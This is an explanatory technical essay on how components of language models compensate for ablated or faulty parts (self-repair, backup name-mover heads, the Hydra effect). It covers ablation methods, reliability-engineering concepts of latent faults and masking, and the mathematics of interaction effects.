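# How parts of a neural network compensate for one another's faults, and why this hides defects

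## What it means for one part of a network to cover for another

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Inside a large network, many parts work on the same input, and their jobs overlap. If a researcher removes one part, or if one goes wrong, the others often change their own outputs and make up for some of what was lost. This is compensation. Researchers who study language models mostly call it self-repair, though the term doesn't imply that the network has a purpose in doing it. Compensation keeps the output good as long as the compensating parts work, so it can hide a defect from anyone who judges the network by its output.

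Suppose a language model (a network that predicts how a text continues) has two parts, A and B, and either one alone can supply the answer "Rome" after the words "The Colosseum is in". If A breaks, B still supplies the answer, so a tester who tries this prompt and a thousand similar ones gets the right city each time. The model scores the same as it did before A broke, even though losing B would now make it fail.

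Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this arrangement as an OR gate. Corrupting either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still holds its correct value, so a search that corrupts one part at a time would miss both. If the model needed both parts (an AND gate), the same search would find both. For the OR gate, they recommend the reverse search, which starts from a run on a wrong prompt, where A and B both hold wrong values, and restores one part at a time. Restoring either one brings back the right answer.

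*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies an example from the philosophy of causation to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the usual test, whether it would have broken anyway, implies that neither of them broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, they call it preemption. Mueller counts the known backups in language models as preemption, and when he wrote, nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large one. He says that more often several causes add up, each making a measurable contribution. Real compensation is also usually partial. An OR gate, in which either input alone produces the full output, is therefore a limiting case that shows the logic but is a little too neat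 to describe any actual model.

### How a transformer adds up its answer

Most of the relevant experiments use transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum, computes something and adds the result back in. The work in a layer falls to two kinds of unit. Attention heads, many of them side by side, move information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP layer, a bank of neurons, then processes each position separately. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, the stream after layer $l$ is

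$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ is the output of the attention heads in that layer and $m^l$ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the sum to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed matrix. Out comes one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further formula turns the scores into probabilities. Adding 0.5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any rival by about 1.65.

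A component is any part whose output we can change separately, such as a head, a layer or a single neuron. Because the stream is a sum, the logit of "Rome" is also a sum as long as the rescaling stays fixed, so we can calculate how much each head and each MLP layer contributed to it.

The same sum makes compensation possible. A component in layer 20 receives only the total of everything upstream, so removing the output of the head in layer 18 changes that total and may change the later component's output. Elhage and colleagues noticed hints that some heads and neurons cancel what others have written to the stream by reading it and writing its negative. If what such a component cancels is removed, the cancelling stops too. The final rescaling also contributes to compensation, because removing a component tends to shrink the sum and the rescaling then enlarges whatever remains.

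McGrath and colleagues reduce the idea to a toy model with one input $u$, one component $x$ that normally equals $u$, and an output $y = x + f(x,u)$. The function $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. If $x$ is forced to zero, $y$ still equals $u$, so someone who looks only at $y$ can't tell whether $x$ is working or has been set to zero.

### Removing a part on purpose

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output as the network runs and let the rest of the computation continue. Three common replacements are zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over many texts (mean ablation), and its output on some other text (resample ablation).

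The choice of replacement value matters. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning inside most networks, and an average can be a value that never occurs. Mueller cites an example from Nanda in which the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a value the pair never takes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the same objection from Chan and colleagues, that zeros and means both move a model too far from its possible activations. Resampling avoids this problem but adds noise. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied a good deal from one replacement to the next.

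*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a sharper criticism. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, and places every ablation on a scale $\lambda$. At $+1$ the component has its normal value. At $0$ it is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which is true. At $-1$ it has its value on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, which makes the halfway point 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the true statement puts it at $\lambda = -2$, well past its value on the false one. The experimenter meant to remove a signal but has added a strong one in the opposite direction. Two studies can therefore report different amounts of compensation for the same component because they disturbed it by different amounts.

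### Direct effect, total effect and the size of the repair

An ablation can measure either the direct or the total effect of changing a component. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the intact run. The total effect is the change when later components are allowed to react. Without compensation, one would expect the total effect of removing a useful component to be at least as large as the direct effect, since the removal might also disrupt later components.

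Often it is smaller, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by the gap:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the observed change in the score of the correct next token, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's own contribution. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Ablation reduces that contribution to about zero, so the logit would drop by 0.5 if everything else were frozen, but it drops by only 0.2. The difference, $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, is the amount the rest of the network compensated for.

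That 0.3 is a net figure. If removing the head also reduced some later component's contribution by 0.1, the others must have added 0.4. Very different networks can also produce the same figure. In one, a backup contributes nothing while the head works and adds 0.3 once the head is removed, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and most of the support for the answer remains. In another, a later component opposes the head by subtracting 0.3 and stops when the head is removed, so the total falls from 0.2 to zero and no support remains. Both networks lose 0.2, so both score 0.3 for self-repair, but only the first has a backup. Ahmad and colleagues call the opposing component a counterweight and argue that much of what passes for repair comes from counterweights.

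A component's total effect depends on which other components are available, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that its causal importance does too. A head that scores near zero in the intact network may perform the whole task after someone removes its neighbour.

### Fault, error, failure

Reliability engineers have long had terms for describing hidden defects. The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which grew out of a joint committee set up in 1980. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the Colosseum example, the damaged weights in A are the fault, the wrong number that A adds to the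 stream is the error, and "Paris" on the screen would be the failure. A fault does not always lead to a failure, because it stays dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never reach the output.

When compensation stops the chain before the output, the result is masking. Avižienis and colleagues warn that systematic masking will "conceal a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy", which is why practical designs usually pair it with error detection. The car industry calls a fault that goes undetected in this way, such as a broken A behind a working B, a latent fault. The chip maker Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, defines a latent fault as one of several faults that do harm in combination, and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects within a set time.

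Masking a fault is different from silent data corruption, a term from computer hardware. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists the four classes that the Open Compute Project, an industry body, uses for the outcomes of hardware faults: benign (the output is unaffected), corrected, detected but not correctable, and silent (the output is wrong and the error goes undetected). A masked fault counts as benign, while silent corruption of a system's final output is already a failure. "Benign" describes only the output on that occasion, and the next fault may still cause an error.

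A fairly pure case of masking comes from a production system. In December 2024, engineers at the AI company Anthropic found that some of the servers running its language model, Claude, occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. This exposed a deeper bug in a routine for quickly finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the workaround had been masking this bug. The company's evaluations had missed the problems caused by this bug and two others, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". All three bugs were in the software and settings that served the model, not in its weights, so the case is not evidence about attention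 heads covering for one another.

### What can go wrong in something that does not wear out

Using a network doesn't change its weights the way braking wears down brake pads, which raises the question of what it would mean for a component to fail. Nobody wrote a specification for an attention head either, a difficulty the reliability literature mostly does not address. An engineer can test a brake valve against its data sheet, but to call a head defective, one has to argue from its effect on the output or from what it did before some change, so the phrase "adjudged or hypothesized" fits its faults rather well.

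In the simplest kind of failure, nothing in the network changes. Training has set the weights so that the network behaves wrongly on some inputs, and the fault has no effect until such an input arrives. Whether one part covers for another can also depend on the input. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two may look interchangeable. If the political neuron is faulty, the geographical one covers for it on any question that also mentions a river, but not on a question that is purely about elections.

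Training can also cause damage that does not come from the data. A faulty chip may produce wrong numbers during training without raising an alarm. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how these errors can pass into the weights while the usual progress measures look normal, and how they sometimes stay hidden as they degrade the final model. The effect depends on where the error occurs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network uses and discards a wrong intermediate value, whereas a wrong weight gradient (the signal by which training adjusts a weight) directly changes the weights. Such events are no longer rare. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions in a 54-day stretch of training to silent corruption, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

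Developers also change finished models by retraining them on new material, pruning parts of them, or storing their weights less precisely to compress them. Avižienis and colleagues count any modification during use as a development process, which can introduce faults just as the original development could. Compression hurts larger language models more, according to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026). An edit that damaged only a backup could leave every test score unchanged.

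Finally, the fault may be in the hardware rather than the weights. Chips age, and some leave the factory with defects that appear only under load. Tyagi and colleagues give the example of a flipped bit in the exponent of a stored number, which turns 3.141 into 3248.

An ablation does not closely imitate any of these faults. It replaces a component's output with zero, an average, or a value from ordinary text, while a real fault may produce a number a thousand times too large, or one that is subtly wrong on a single topic. McGrath and colleagues note that such an ablation would never occur when their model is in use. The fact that a network compensates well for a missing head is therefore weak evidence that it would compensate well for a corrupted one.

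### Redundancy that nobody ordered

Engineers add redundancy to a system after deciding which faults it must survive. They install a spare, estimate the share of faults it will catch, and add a detector that reports when the spare has taken over. Avižienis and colleagues call this protective redundancy. They also describe unintentional redundancy, which they think is almost impossible to keep out of any system, and which may stop an error from becoming a failure.

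The redundancy in language models seems to be unintentional. It does not require dropout, a training technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network so that the others learn to work without them. Dropout was an early suspected cause, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without it. Dropout may still encourage compensation in other models.

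Nobody chose which faults this redundancy covers, and it includes nothing to detect them. It is also doubtful that its parts fail independently. According to Microchip's glossary, duplicating an element does not protect against systematic failures, which have a deterministic cause such as a design mistake, because both copies will fail in the same way. Two attention heads are not copies of each other, but the same training run on the same body of text shaped them both, so an engineer would want evidence before assuming that they fail independently.

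## Theory: why tests of an intact system cannot see a covered fault

How much a spare part improves reliability depends partly on whether it fails independently of the part it covers, and partly on how long the first failure can go unnoticed. Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of that delay is.

### The price of not looking

Suppose a machine has a primary part and a backup, and runs as long as either works. Each part fails at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. When the primary fails, the backup takes over and nobody notices until the next inspection. Inspectors check the machine every $T$ hours and repair whatever has broken.

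Write $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_B$ for the failure rates of the primary and the backup. The chance that the primary is already dead $t$ hours after an inspection is about $\lambda_P t$, provided that this is small. It climbs from zero to $\lambda_P T$ over the interval, so on average it is $\lambda_P T/2$. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on safety systems, derive the same figure and read it as the average share of the time that a part spends dead between tests. The machine fails if the backup fails during that time, so its failure rate is about

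$$\lambda_B \times \frac{\lambda_P T}{2}.$$

With an inspection every 10 hours, this comes to $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour, or one failure in two billion hours. With an inspection every 10,000 hours, a little over a year, it is $5 \times 10^{-7}$, or one failure in two million hours. The second machine fails a thousand times as often as the first, even though their parts are identical. A machine with no backup fails 20,000 times as often as the first, but only 20 times as often as the second. If nobody ever inspects the machine, the approximation no longer holds. On average, one of the two parts fails after 50,000 hours and the survivor lasts another 100,000, so the backup lengthens the machine's average life by only half.

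The formula counts only cases where the primary fails first. If the backup can also fail unnoticed, the reverse order adds the same amount again. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, advises aircraft makers to account for the order of failures where it matters, and to treat the risk as growing with the number of flights over which a failure can stay hidden.

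We can multiply the two rates only if the failures are independent. Suppose one failure in ten takes out both parts at once. These shared failures alone stop the machine at a rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is 2,000 times the figure for $T = 10$ and twice the figure for $T = 10{,}000$. Inspecting more often doesn't prevent them, because both parts fail together and an inspection has no chance to find one failed part while the other still works. Lundteigen and Rausand give an example with three components, two of which must work, with yearly tests and the same one-in-ten share. Shared failures account for about 87% of the time that group is out of action.

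A neural network's weights don't wear out with time, so it makes more sense to count modifications than hours. Suppose each round of retraining has a 1% chance of damaging part A and, independently, a 1% chance of damaging part B, and the output suffers only when both are damaged. If someone examines both parts after every round and repairs any damage, the output suffers only when a single round damages both, and the chance of that over 50 rounds is about 0.5%. If the developers test only the output, they can't detect damage to just one part, however many prompts they use, so the damage stays. After 50 rounds, the chance that both parts are broken is then about 16%.

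### Two ways for an output to stay the same

Removing a part on purpose to see what happens is an obvious way to inspect a network, but can mislead. In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$, and they give two functions $f$ that leave $y$ unchanged when someone sets $x$ to zero. The first is the self-repairing $f$, which is zero while $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. The second is erasure, $f = -x$.

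If $u = 2$, the output under self-repair is 2 before and after the removal, because $f$ rises from 0 to 2. Under erasure, the output is 0 before and after, because $f$ rises from $-2$ to 0. Both networks therefore score 2 for self-repair, though the rise in $f$ preserves a useful output only in the first.

Removing $f$ alone distinguishes the two networks. In the erasing network, this lets $x$ through, and the output jumps from 0 to 2. In the self-repairing network, nothing changes because $f$ was contributing nothing. The output collapses only when $x$ and $f$ are both removed, so removing one component does not reveal the backup.

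Removing $x$ from the toy also reveals little about how it handles other kinds of damage. Under the self-repair rule, a corrupted $x$ of 1,000 gives an output of 1,002, because $f$ adds 2 no matter what is wrong with $x$. The alternative rule $f = u - x$ behaves identically when $x$ is intact or zero, but it corrects any wrong value. An experimenter who only sets $x$ to zero could not tell which rule the network follows. McGrath and colleagues call these circuits stylised, but "surprisingly good models" of what they observed.

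### A backup and a bystander with the same record

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that intact-state scores cannot detect a backup. An intact-state score depends only on three facts about a single component, all measured while the rest of the network works normally: the component's activation (the value it produces), the slope of the network's output with respect to that value, and the change in the output when that component alone is ablated. The usual methods of ranking components by importance, whether they use ablations or gradients, rely on such scores.

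A network can contain a backup component and an irrelevant component for which the three facts are identical (Proposition 1). Every intact-state score therefore gives the two components the same value. A better formula can't distinguish them, because the measurements don't contain the information needed to do so.

The proof constructs such a network. Let the margin be the lead of the right answer's logit over that of a wrong answer, and let the intact margin be 2. Then the construction amounts to

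$$\text{margin} = 2\,[\,q + (1-q)\,a\,],$$

where $q$ is 1 while the primary works and 0 once it is gone, and $a$ is the backup's activation, normally 1 and 0 after ablation. A third component, the bystander, also has an activation of 1 but appears nowhere in the formula. This is an OR gate, since either the primary or the backup is enough for the full margin.

| What the experimenter removes | Margin when the candidate is the backup | Margin when the candidate is the bystander |
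|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| The candidate | 2 | 2 |
| The primary | 2 | 2 |
| The primary and the candidate | 0 | 2 |

The first three rows are the same for the backup and the bystander. The slope of the margin with respect to the backup's activation is $2(1-q)$, which is zero as long as $q = 1$, and the slope with respect to the bystander's activation is always zero. Only the last row differs between the two, and it requires removing two components.

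$q$ and $a$ play the same role in the formula, since we can rewrite the bracket as $1 - (1-q)(1-a)$. The primary therefore also has a slope of zero and an ablation effect of zero. Someone who removed components one at a time would conclude that neither of the two does anything, although the answer depends entirely on them.

If the primary actually breaks, the margin is still 2, but ablating the backup now lowers it by 2, whereas before it had no effect. If the primary is only half broken, with $q = 0.5$, the margin is also still 2, and ablating the backup lowers it by 1. Removing components one at a time can therefore detect a covered fault after it has happened, provided that someone ran the same scan before the fault and kept the results. Without the earlier scan, the damaged network looks like a healthy one in which the backup happens to contribute that much to the margin.

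### Adding up the interactions

The difference between the backup and the bystander lies in how they combine with the primary, and an interaction is a way of measuring this. Write $\delta_M$ for the margin lost when we remove a set of components $M$. For a primary $P$ and a backup $B$, the interaction is the joint loss minus the separate losses:

$$I_{PB} = \delta_{PB} - \delta_P - \delta_B.$$

In the OR gate, both separate losses are 0 and the joint loss is 2, so the interaction is 2, the entire joint loss.

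Larger groups need one more step. For three components, we take the joint loss and subtract the three separate losses and the three pairwise interactions. What remains is the part that appears only when all three are gone. The general rule, a standard piece of combinatorics called the Möbius transform, is

$$I_T = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, \delta_R, \qquad \delta_M = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq M} I_T,$$

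where $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$. The left-hand formula defines the interaction of a group from the losses of all its subgroups. The right-hand one runs the other way and rebuilds any joint loss by adding up the interactions of every subgroup, with single components counted as groups of one. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the same decomposition for experiments that replace a set of activations with their values on another prompt.

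Proposition 2 applies this to a candidate $u$ and a set $S$ of primaries. The cost of removing $u$ once the primaries are gone is the joint loss of $S$ and $u$ together, minus the loss of $S$ alone. If we write out both losses as sums of interactions, every group that does not include $u$ appears in both sums and cancels. The groups that include $u$ remain, and one of them is $u$ by itself. Hence

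$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\emptyset \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

The left side is the change in $u$'s effect when the primaries are removed. The right side is the sum of all interactions, of any size, that link $u$ to one or more primaries. In the OR gate, the left side is $2 - 0$ and the right side is the single interaction $I_{PB} = 2$.

The result is more useful when there are several primaries. Suppose two primaries and a backup can each supply the full margin. Removing any one or two of them leaves the margin unchanged, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero, and testing every pair would reveal nothing. Only removing all three lowers the margin, by 2. Removing both primaries together and then testing each remaining component would find the backup in one pass, because the left side of the equation already includes the three-way interaction, so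 it doesn't need to be calculated separately.

### What the sign of an interaction means

An interaction can be positive, zero or negative. The table below shows four arrangements of two components, $P$ and $B$. Each arrangement has an intact margin of 2. The entries are losses of margin, so a negative number means that the margin goes up.

| Arrangement | Remove P | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Remove B once P is gone |
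|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Each adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| P feeds B, and the answer needs both | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| P adds 4, and B takes away half of what P adds | 2 | −2 | 2 | +2 | 0 |

When two parts back each other up in parallel, removing both causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, because when only one is removed, the other covers for it. In a serial chain, the loss from removing both is smaller than the sum. Once one link is removed, removing the other does no further damage, so adding the separate losses counts the same damage twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the interaction as the change in one component's effect when the other has already been removed. It is positive if the component then matters more and negative if it matters less.

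A positive interaction can come from a counterweight as well as a backup. In the last row, $B$ is a counterweight and the interaction is +2. Removing $B$ used to help by 2 and now makes no difference, so the loss from removing it has risen from −2 to 0. With a backup, that loss rises from 0 to 2. The increase is the same in both cases, so only the starting and ending values show which case it is.

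*Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids this problem by comparing magnitudes. It takes the squared size of the output shift caused by ablating $u$, measured over the whole vocabulary and weighted by the probability the intact model gives each token. The score is this value with the primaries gone minus the value with them present. If we simply square the margins in the table, the backup scores $4 - 0 = 4$ and the counterweight $0 - 4 = -4$. But squaring discards direction, so a component that does slight harm with the primaries present and great harm with them gone also gets a positive score.

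The sign of the interaction is reversed in some of the literature. The OR gate's margin is 2 with both parts, 2 with either one alone, and 0 with neither. We count losses from removal here, so the interaction is +2. If we instead count gains from addition, $P$ alone adds 2, $B$ alone adds 2, and both together add only 2, so the interaction is −2. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use both conventions. They count losses when two components are ablated, but they also define an interaction between one component and everything that runs past it in the residual stream, and redundancy makes that interaction negative.

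Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, also count gains, and argue that a signed number for each pair is the wrong way to describe interactions. Their example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. If even one input is unknown and replaced by a random value, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there is no gain until all three inputs are known. One family of standard interaction scores gives every pair a zero. Another spreads the three-way effect over the pairs as values of plus or minus a quarter, which a reader could easily mistake for real pairwise relations. The proof covers this example, and the authors extend the point to cases in which the whole effect arises from groups of three or more inputs, but they don't claim that signed pair scores always fail.

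Their alternative is to report three numbers for each component, based on how much it adds in different contexts. A context is a choice of which other components are present. Uniqueness is the least the component adds in any context. Redundancy is what it adds on its own minus that least amount. Synergy is the most it adds in any context minus what it adds on its own. In the OR gate, the backup adds 2 on its own and 0 when the primary is present, so its redundancy is 2 and the other two numbers are 0. The counterweight in the table adds 0 on its own and −2 when $P$ is present. Its redundancy is also 2, but its uniqueness is −2, which distinguishes it from the backup. In the serial chain, $B$ has a synergy of 2, and its other two numbers are 0. The three numbers distinguish the arrangements better than a single sign can, but calculating them exactly requires a measurement for every possible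 set of components, and the number of sets doubles with each component added.

### How many combinations there are

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. Ablating each head once takes 144 runs. Ablating every pair would take 10,296 runs, and ablating every group of three would take 487,344.

Testing that many combinations can take less time than their number suggests. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that one scan of all 144 heads, on 48 prompts, took 2.9 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take three and a half minutes, and all the triples less than three hours. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, needed 180 seconds for a single scan. Its 523,776 pairs would take about 26 hours, and its 178 million triples about a year. Running many processors in parallel would shorten this,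 so for models of that size, testing all the pairs is practical, and testing all the triples depends on the budget for processors.

Trying every combination is impractical for larger groups. The best-studied circuit in GPT-2 small has three primary heads and eight documented backups. Finding these eleven heads by trying every group of that size would take about $9 \times 10^{15}$ runs, or roughly six million years at the speed above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that methods guaranteed to account for every interaction are intractable for the models people now care about.

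Proposition 2 offers a shortcut for finding backups. If the three primaries are known, 141 heads remain as candidates, and each must be removed once with the primaries present and once with them removed. With one more run that removes only the primaries, the total is 283 runs, not counting the run on the intact model. Measuring only the pairwise interactions between candidates and primaries would take 567 runs and would still miss any effect that appears only when two or more primaries are removed. How well the shortcut finds real backups has to be tested in the experiments that remove several parts at once.

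This method requires someone to name the primaries first, and in a pure OR gate, ablating heads one at a time would not find them. Trying every head as the primary means searching over pairs again, and trying every pair means searching over triples. Direct effects partly solve this problem. In the toy model of McGrath and colleagues, setting $x$ to zero has no total effect, but $x$ still has a direct effect of $u$, because it adds $u$ directly to the output. Researchers can measure direct effects in a transformer without removing anything, and a component with a large direct effect and a small total effect is a good first candidate for a primary.

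### What the theorems assume

Proposition 1 is an existence result, so its proof needs only one specially built network and one input. It doesn't show how often real networks resemble that one. The backup in the built network is also perfectly dormant, which a real backup probably isn't.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some leakage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the usual operations of a modern transformer, such as its attention weights, normalisation and smooth activation functions, are real-analytic. A real-analytic function of one variable that is constant over any interval is constant everywhere. Suppose a primary is gradually turned down from full strength to nothing, and the effect of removing its backup is measured at each strength. If that effect were exactly zero over any interval, it would also be zero once the primary was off, and the component would not be a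 backup. The OR formula is consistent with this, since the backup's effect is zero only at exactly $q = 1$. The leak has no lower limit, though, and may be too small to distinguish from noise or rounding error. The argument also fails for networks whose activation functions have corners.

The proposition also covers only measurements of one component at a time, and some measurements on an intact network involve two. In the OR gate, the slope for the backup is $2(1-q)$. If an experimenter turns the primary down by 1%, the backup's slope rises from 0 to 0.02, while the bystander's stays at 0. This distinguishes the backup from the bystander while leaving the margin at 2. The proposition also doesn't rule out recording which heads tend to be active together, or reading the weights to see which components are connected. A broader set of prompts might help too, if the primary contributes nothing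 on some of them and the backup's effect becomes visible.

Proposition 2 is an identity, so it holds for any network and does not assume that effects are small or additive. But its quantities depend on the experiment as well as the network. A different replacement value or set of prompts gives different losses and so different interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it is at most the size of the change in the component, times the size of the change in the rest, times the curvature of the computation that follows. A replacement that changes the component only slightly can therefore show little interaction in a network where a larger change would show a lot.

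The choice of primaries also matters, because the right-hand side is a sum and its terms can cancel. Suppose $B$ backs up $P_1$ but needs a signal from $P_2$ to do so. Removing $P_1$ raises $B$'s effect from 0 to 2. Removing both $P_1$ and $P_2$ eliminates the margin, so removing $B$ as well has no effect. The pairwise interaction between $B$ and $P_1$ is +2 and the three-way interaction is −2, so they add up to zero. An experimenter who removed both primaries would have disabled the backup along with the part it covers, and would wrongly conclude that $B$ plays no role.

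## Experiments that remove one part at a time

Researchers found the first clear case of compensation in a language model by accident, while trying to explain how a small model performs one simple task.

### How GPT-2 small picks a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on sentences about two people with the last word missing. In one of them, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text ends after "John gave a drink to". The natural next word is the indirect object, "Mary", so they called the task indirect object identification. They generated prompts from 15 templates and 100 first names, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

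One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The study traced something like this procedure to 26 attention heads. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and copies information mostly from the tokens with the most weight. In this circuit, heads in the early and middle layers detect the repeated name and steer later heads away from it. Three later heads, called name movers, then copy the remaining name to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero. On average they put 59% of their attention on the correct name. If a name mover attended only to one name, that name would be among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10,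 instead lower the score of the names they attend to.

To find the name movers, the researchers measured each head's approximate direct effect. They replaced one head's output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, held every other head at its original output, and let only the MLP layers recompute. A few heads in the last layers had the largest effects.

### Three heads gone, and 5% lost

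Each class of heads in the circuit had several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had found all at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form but with three unrelated names. The average keeps information about the grammar but not about which name is correct.

The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4. On an average prompt, the odds in favour of the right name fell from about 35 to 1 to about 29 to 1. A tester who checked only which name the model chose would probably not notice the change. The experiment removed the whole class of name movers, a small group, so the 5% drop is little guide to the effect of removing just one.

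With the name movers still removed, the researchers searched again for heads that directly affect the output, and found new ones. They kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like the original name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the wrong name, and one attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers its score. The two heads that normally lower the right name's score also did so less, and head 10.7 even began to raise it. The backups therefore account for only part of the 95% that survived, and the change in these two heads accounts for another part.

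Later measurements suggest that the backup heads are partly active even in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured one of them, head 10.6, and found that its direct contribution to the right name was +0.07 in the intact model and rose to +0.21 when the name movers were removed. A randomly chosen head stayed near +0.01. Rushing and Nanda saw backup heads moving names on ordinary text with nothing removed, which suggests that "backup" describes their role in this task better than it describes the heads themselves.

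Ahmad and colleagues gradually weakened a signal in the circuit and measured ten heads downstream of it. In seven, the contribution to the answer rose roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, with no sign of a switch that flips once the signal is gone. They call all seven counterweights and conclude that the reported backup was the release of opposition that was already present. But their formal definition of a counterweight covers any component whose contribution rises as the signal falls. That includes a head that helps a little in the intact model and more after damage, which most people would call a backup. The result is good evidence against a hidden switch, but weaker evidence that the network has no spare capacity.

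The backups also made the explanation of the circuit harder to test. One test is to keep only the heads in the circuit, knock out all the others, and compare the result with the full model. The complete circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, while a cruder version, without the backups or the two opposing heads, came within 0.1. The cruder version therefore looked slightly better on this test, and its gaps showed up clearly only when Wang and colleagues removed further heads from both the circuit and the model. Similarly, in their early tests on MLP layers, the model stayed good at the task when they removed any single layer except the first, but could not do it when they removed all the layers after the first together.

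### Every layer of a larger model

Wang and colleagues had seen the effect on one task in one small model, and asked whether it occurs elsewhere. McGrath and colleagues looked for it in a seven-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). For each prompt, they took the model's most probable next token and measured each attention and MLP layer's direct effect on that token's logit, along with the total effect of ablating the layer.

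For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which suggests compensation. The two measures barely correlated except in the last layers, so ranking the layers by one would give quite a different order from ranking them by the other.

To see where the missing effect went, the researchers compared what each later layer contributed before and after an ablation. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed far more than before, the other attention layers hardly changed, and several MLP layers suppressed the answer less than usual. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They acknowledge that the name is loose, since sometimes only one layer compensates, and the compensation is usually weaker than the original effect.

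For the full set of prompts they added up these changes. After the ablation of attention layer $k$, the compensation is

$$\text{CE} = \sum_{l > k} \Delta\text{DE}(a^l) + \sum_{l \geq k} \Delta\text{DE}(m^l),$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in a layer's direct effect. The second sum starts at $k$ because the MLP in a layer comes after the attention heads in the same layer.

They then plotted compensation against the direct effect of the removed layer, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures how consistently compensation scales with the direct effect, while the fraction restored is given by the slope. Suppose a layer contributes 1 on one prompt and 2 on another, and after its removal the later layers restore 0.7 and 1.4. The line fits perfectly, although 30% of the contribution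 is still missing each time. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, and in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

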